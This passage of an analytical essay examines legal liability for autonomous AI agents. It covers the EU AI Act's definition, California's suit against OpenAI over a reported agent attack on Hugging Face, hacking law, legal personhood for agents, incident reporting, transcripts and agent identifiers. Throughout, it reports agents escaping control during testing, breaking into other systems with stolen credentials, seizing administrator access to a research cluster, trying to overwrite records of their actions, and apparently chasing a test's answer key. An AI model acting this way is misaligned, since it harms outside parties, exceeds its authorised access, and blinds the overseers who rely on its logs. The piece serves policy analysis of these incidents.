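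Because the definition includes "varying" levels of autonomy, a system's exact level doesn't affect whether the Act covers it. A company can't avoid the definition by showing that its agent asks for approval before every payment. Even the version of the shop's agent that only matches the owner's prewritten replies to messages would probably qualify, because the model infers which reply fits. Regulators therefore don't have to decide which of the competing scales of autonomy is right.

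They still have to establish what the system is for, because the Act's high-risk categories depend largely on use, such as hiring or credit scoring. They also have to identify the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, who uses it, since the two have different duties. The definition doesn't establish who pays when something goes wrong. It also does little to correct either error about autonomy, because a system that decides almost nothing and one that plans for days can both meet the definition.

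### "Entirely foreseeable"

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) still described the system as having hacked another company "on its own".

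Both descriptions can be right. Under an old common-law rule, someone who keeps a dog they know to be dangerous can be liable for a bite, even though the dog chose whom to bite. The state makes a similar argument. It rejects the word "rogue", but in the next paragraph it describes OpenAI's models as often taking "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". This description helps the state's case, because the better OpenAI knew how its models behaved, the harder it is to call the attack a surprise.

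If a court accepts this approach, it won't matter much that nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face. The state will have to prove what OpenAI knew beforehand, that its precautions fell short, and that its public assurances about safety were misleading. Because the state is suing under California's public nuisance law as well as its unfair competition law, it also has to show that the testing interfered with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. The 27 June alert could matter a great deal. A company might foresee that some agent would escape without foreseeing an attack by 700 of them, and the court may have to decide how specific the foresight must be.

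OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His first point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a risky defence against a claim of foreseeability because it implies that OpenAI knew about the challenge.

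The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without a description of each.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both defendants liable for each, the total could reach $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users instead, the total could reach $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalty.

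### Hacking laws and the missing intent

Another route would be to treat the attack as hacking. At the Senate hearing, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the attack would make them read like a criminal indictment with a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Imagining an employee in the agent's place shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the intent that prosecutors would find hardest to prove. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If an employee had written, as one agent did, that the user had authorised only the target server, that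 would be powerful evidence of such knowledge. But an agent can't be a defendant, and its written reasoning doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company to have such an incident can plead ignorance, because after several incidents everyone knows what agents can do. That is a good argument that a company was careless or reckless, but a weaker one that it acted intentionally, since a bus company knows that some of its buses will eventually crash but doesn't intend any crash.

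A civil case may test the point sooner. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reports. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Ohm told senators they should consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, so intent would be irrelevant. A victim would still have to prove that the company's agent caused the harm, and small developers might find the insurance too expensive.

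### The FTC chairman's tools

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks existing law should come first. According to Brinsa, Ferguson promised at a Reuters event on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports his argument that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

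Ferguson's example works for an obedient tool, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't obedient. His conclusion can still hold if the complaint is that a company tested a disobedient tool carelessly or misled people about its safety. But he would then need evidence about what the company knew and what precautions it took, not just about its instructions.

His record suggests he would want that evidence. In 2024 he dissented when the commission acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that a provider shouldn't be liable merely because others could misuse a product that also had lawful uses. He would have required the provider to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient would break the law. The commission set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

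Ferguson's refusal to treat agents as independent actors is an enforcement position, and Brinsa notes that no statute or court ruling has adopted it. It may still affect companies. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and predicts that businesses will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Those logs would settle many disputes like the one over Kiro. They wouldn't show why an agent chose a step that nobody had authorised, so an investigator would also need the rest of the transcript.

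### Should an agent be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have this status without being conscious, so people can debate legal personhood for AI without first settling whether AI is conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission didn't take up the idea.

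In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They accused its supporters of overvaluing what robots could do and of having a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction", which is a charge of over-attribution. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more practical objection in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), warning that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability and that victims might have no effective way to hold such persons to account. If an agent with £500 in its account causes £50,000 of damage and is solely liable, the victim loses £49,500.

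Supporters can answer that lawmakers could require insurance, or keep the operator liable alongside the agent. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that a capable AI with its own goals has little reason to cooperate with people who can switch it off or change it at will. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would benefit from peaceful trade and risk losing those benefits in a conflict. Their argument depends on future systems having stable goals that property would serve. The July agents seem to have wanted to pass a test, so it isn't clear that owning property would have given them a reason to cooperate.

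Another proposal is to give agents legal duties, which doesn't require giving them all the rights of a person. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out a problem with holding a company liable for its agent's actions as if it were the agent's employer. This kind of liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software can't break a duty it doesn't have. Courts could pretend the agent was human, but LawAI warns that this could hide important differences between people and AI systems. If agents had legal duties, a victim might be able to hold the company liable by showing that its agent broke one.

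Recognising an agent as an actor in law could therefore make it easier to sue the company, though critics of personhood fear the opposite. The result depends on whether the agent's liability replaces the company's or is added to it. Replacing it would have given Air Canada the defence it wanted. If the agent's liability is added, victims could still recover money from the company, but they may not need the law to recognise the agent if negligence law or strict liability already lets them sue the company directly. Some lawmakers have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law, for example, bars the state's government bodies from granting or recognising it.

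### Incident reports that name who did what

A company could answer the four questions about control in every incident report and cite the record that supports each answer. The table shows such a report for the shop's mailing-list accident.

| Question | Answer | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the run? | The owner's timer, at 2 a.m. | Scaffold log |
| Who set the goal? | The owner, who asked the agent to clear the inbox | Instruction file and its edit history |
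| Who chose the means? | The model; no instruction mentioned the list | Transcript |
| Who could have stopped it? | Nobody who was awake; no limit on recipients | Permission settings |

In the Kiro case, the third answer would have shown whether "user error" meant a bad command from an engineer or a bad choice by the tool. For the Medicare breach, a reporting deadline would have mattered more than the content of the report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But its loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so it would exclude a break-in at a foreign health portal that injured no one. And because the deadline starts at discovery, it doesn't help with a breach the company hasn't noticed. At the Senate hearing, Andy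 Kim worried that many agent incidents may never become public.

Writing the reports would take staff time, but the legal risk is a larger burden. California is already using OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company, and other companies may respond by classifying fewer events as incidents. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar promise to AI companies would probably produce more reports, but it would also weaken some lawsuits.

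### Keeping transcripts and letting outsiders read them

Transcripts would have been the most useful evidence for settling the dispute over Moltbook. Li couldn't tell from posting times whether an owner had prompted the agent to found Crustafarianism, but the agent's transcript from that night would probably have shown what started the run and whether anyone had suggested a religion. An owner could still have discussed the idea with the agent earlier, so investigators would also need its saved notes.

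The main drawback of keeping transcripts is that someone could steal the private information in them, which for the shop would include every customer's name, address and complaint. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, which would have covered the gap between the Medicare breach and its disclosure. The logs also need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. The July agents tried to replace records of their actions, and Platformer points out that later agents might do this well enough to prevent people from reconstructing an attack.

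Platformer's columnist had believed that the agents were after an answer key, but corrected himself after a report by outside investigators from METR and Redwood. OpenAI allowed that investigation voluntarily, and it stopped at 13 July. An investigator with legal powers could have continued into the next six days, when agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The public has only the company's short description of that.

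Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts are calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulating. But legal powers don't guarantee good access. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and says it returned little beyond public information and redacted messages, while three invited researchers got about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

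A company may be more open with investigators who aren't preparing to sue it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, benefits from a rule that keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An equivalent agency for AI would need the same protection. It would also need secure facilities and would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they investigate.

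### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that a running AI system could carry an identifier linked to information about it. After an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an identifier that also led to a verified operator could have let him find out who was responsible without waiting for the operator to come forward. On Moltbook, such identifiers could have shown whether the four busiest commenters really had the same owner.

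Nair describes a June 2026 discussion draft, the AI AGENT Act, that would create a registration system for agents and make the Federal Trade Commission the main authority for consumer agents. Some people would lose their anonymity under a registry, including the women who kept AI companions and might not want a government file linking them to a romantic partner. Lawmakers could limit registration to agents that spend money or publish under their own accounts.

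An identifier would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents used stolen credentials and wouldn't have had to present their own. It also wouldn't show who wrote a message. A person could post a manifesto from a registered agent's account, and the official label might make readers more confident that a machine had written it.
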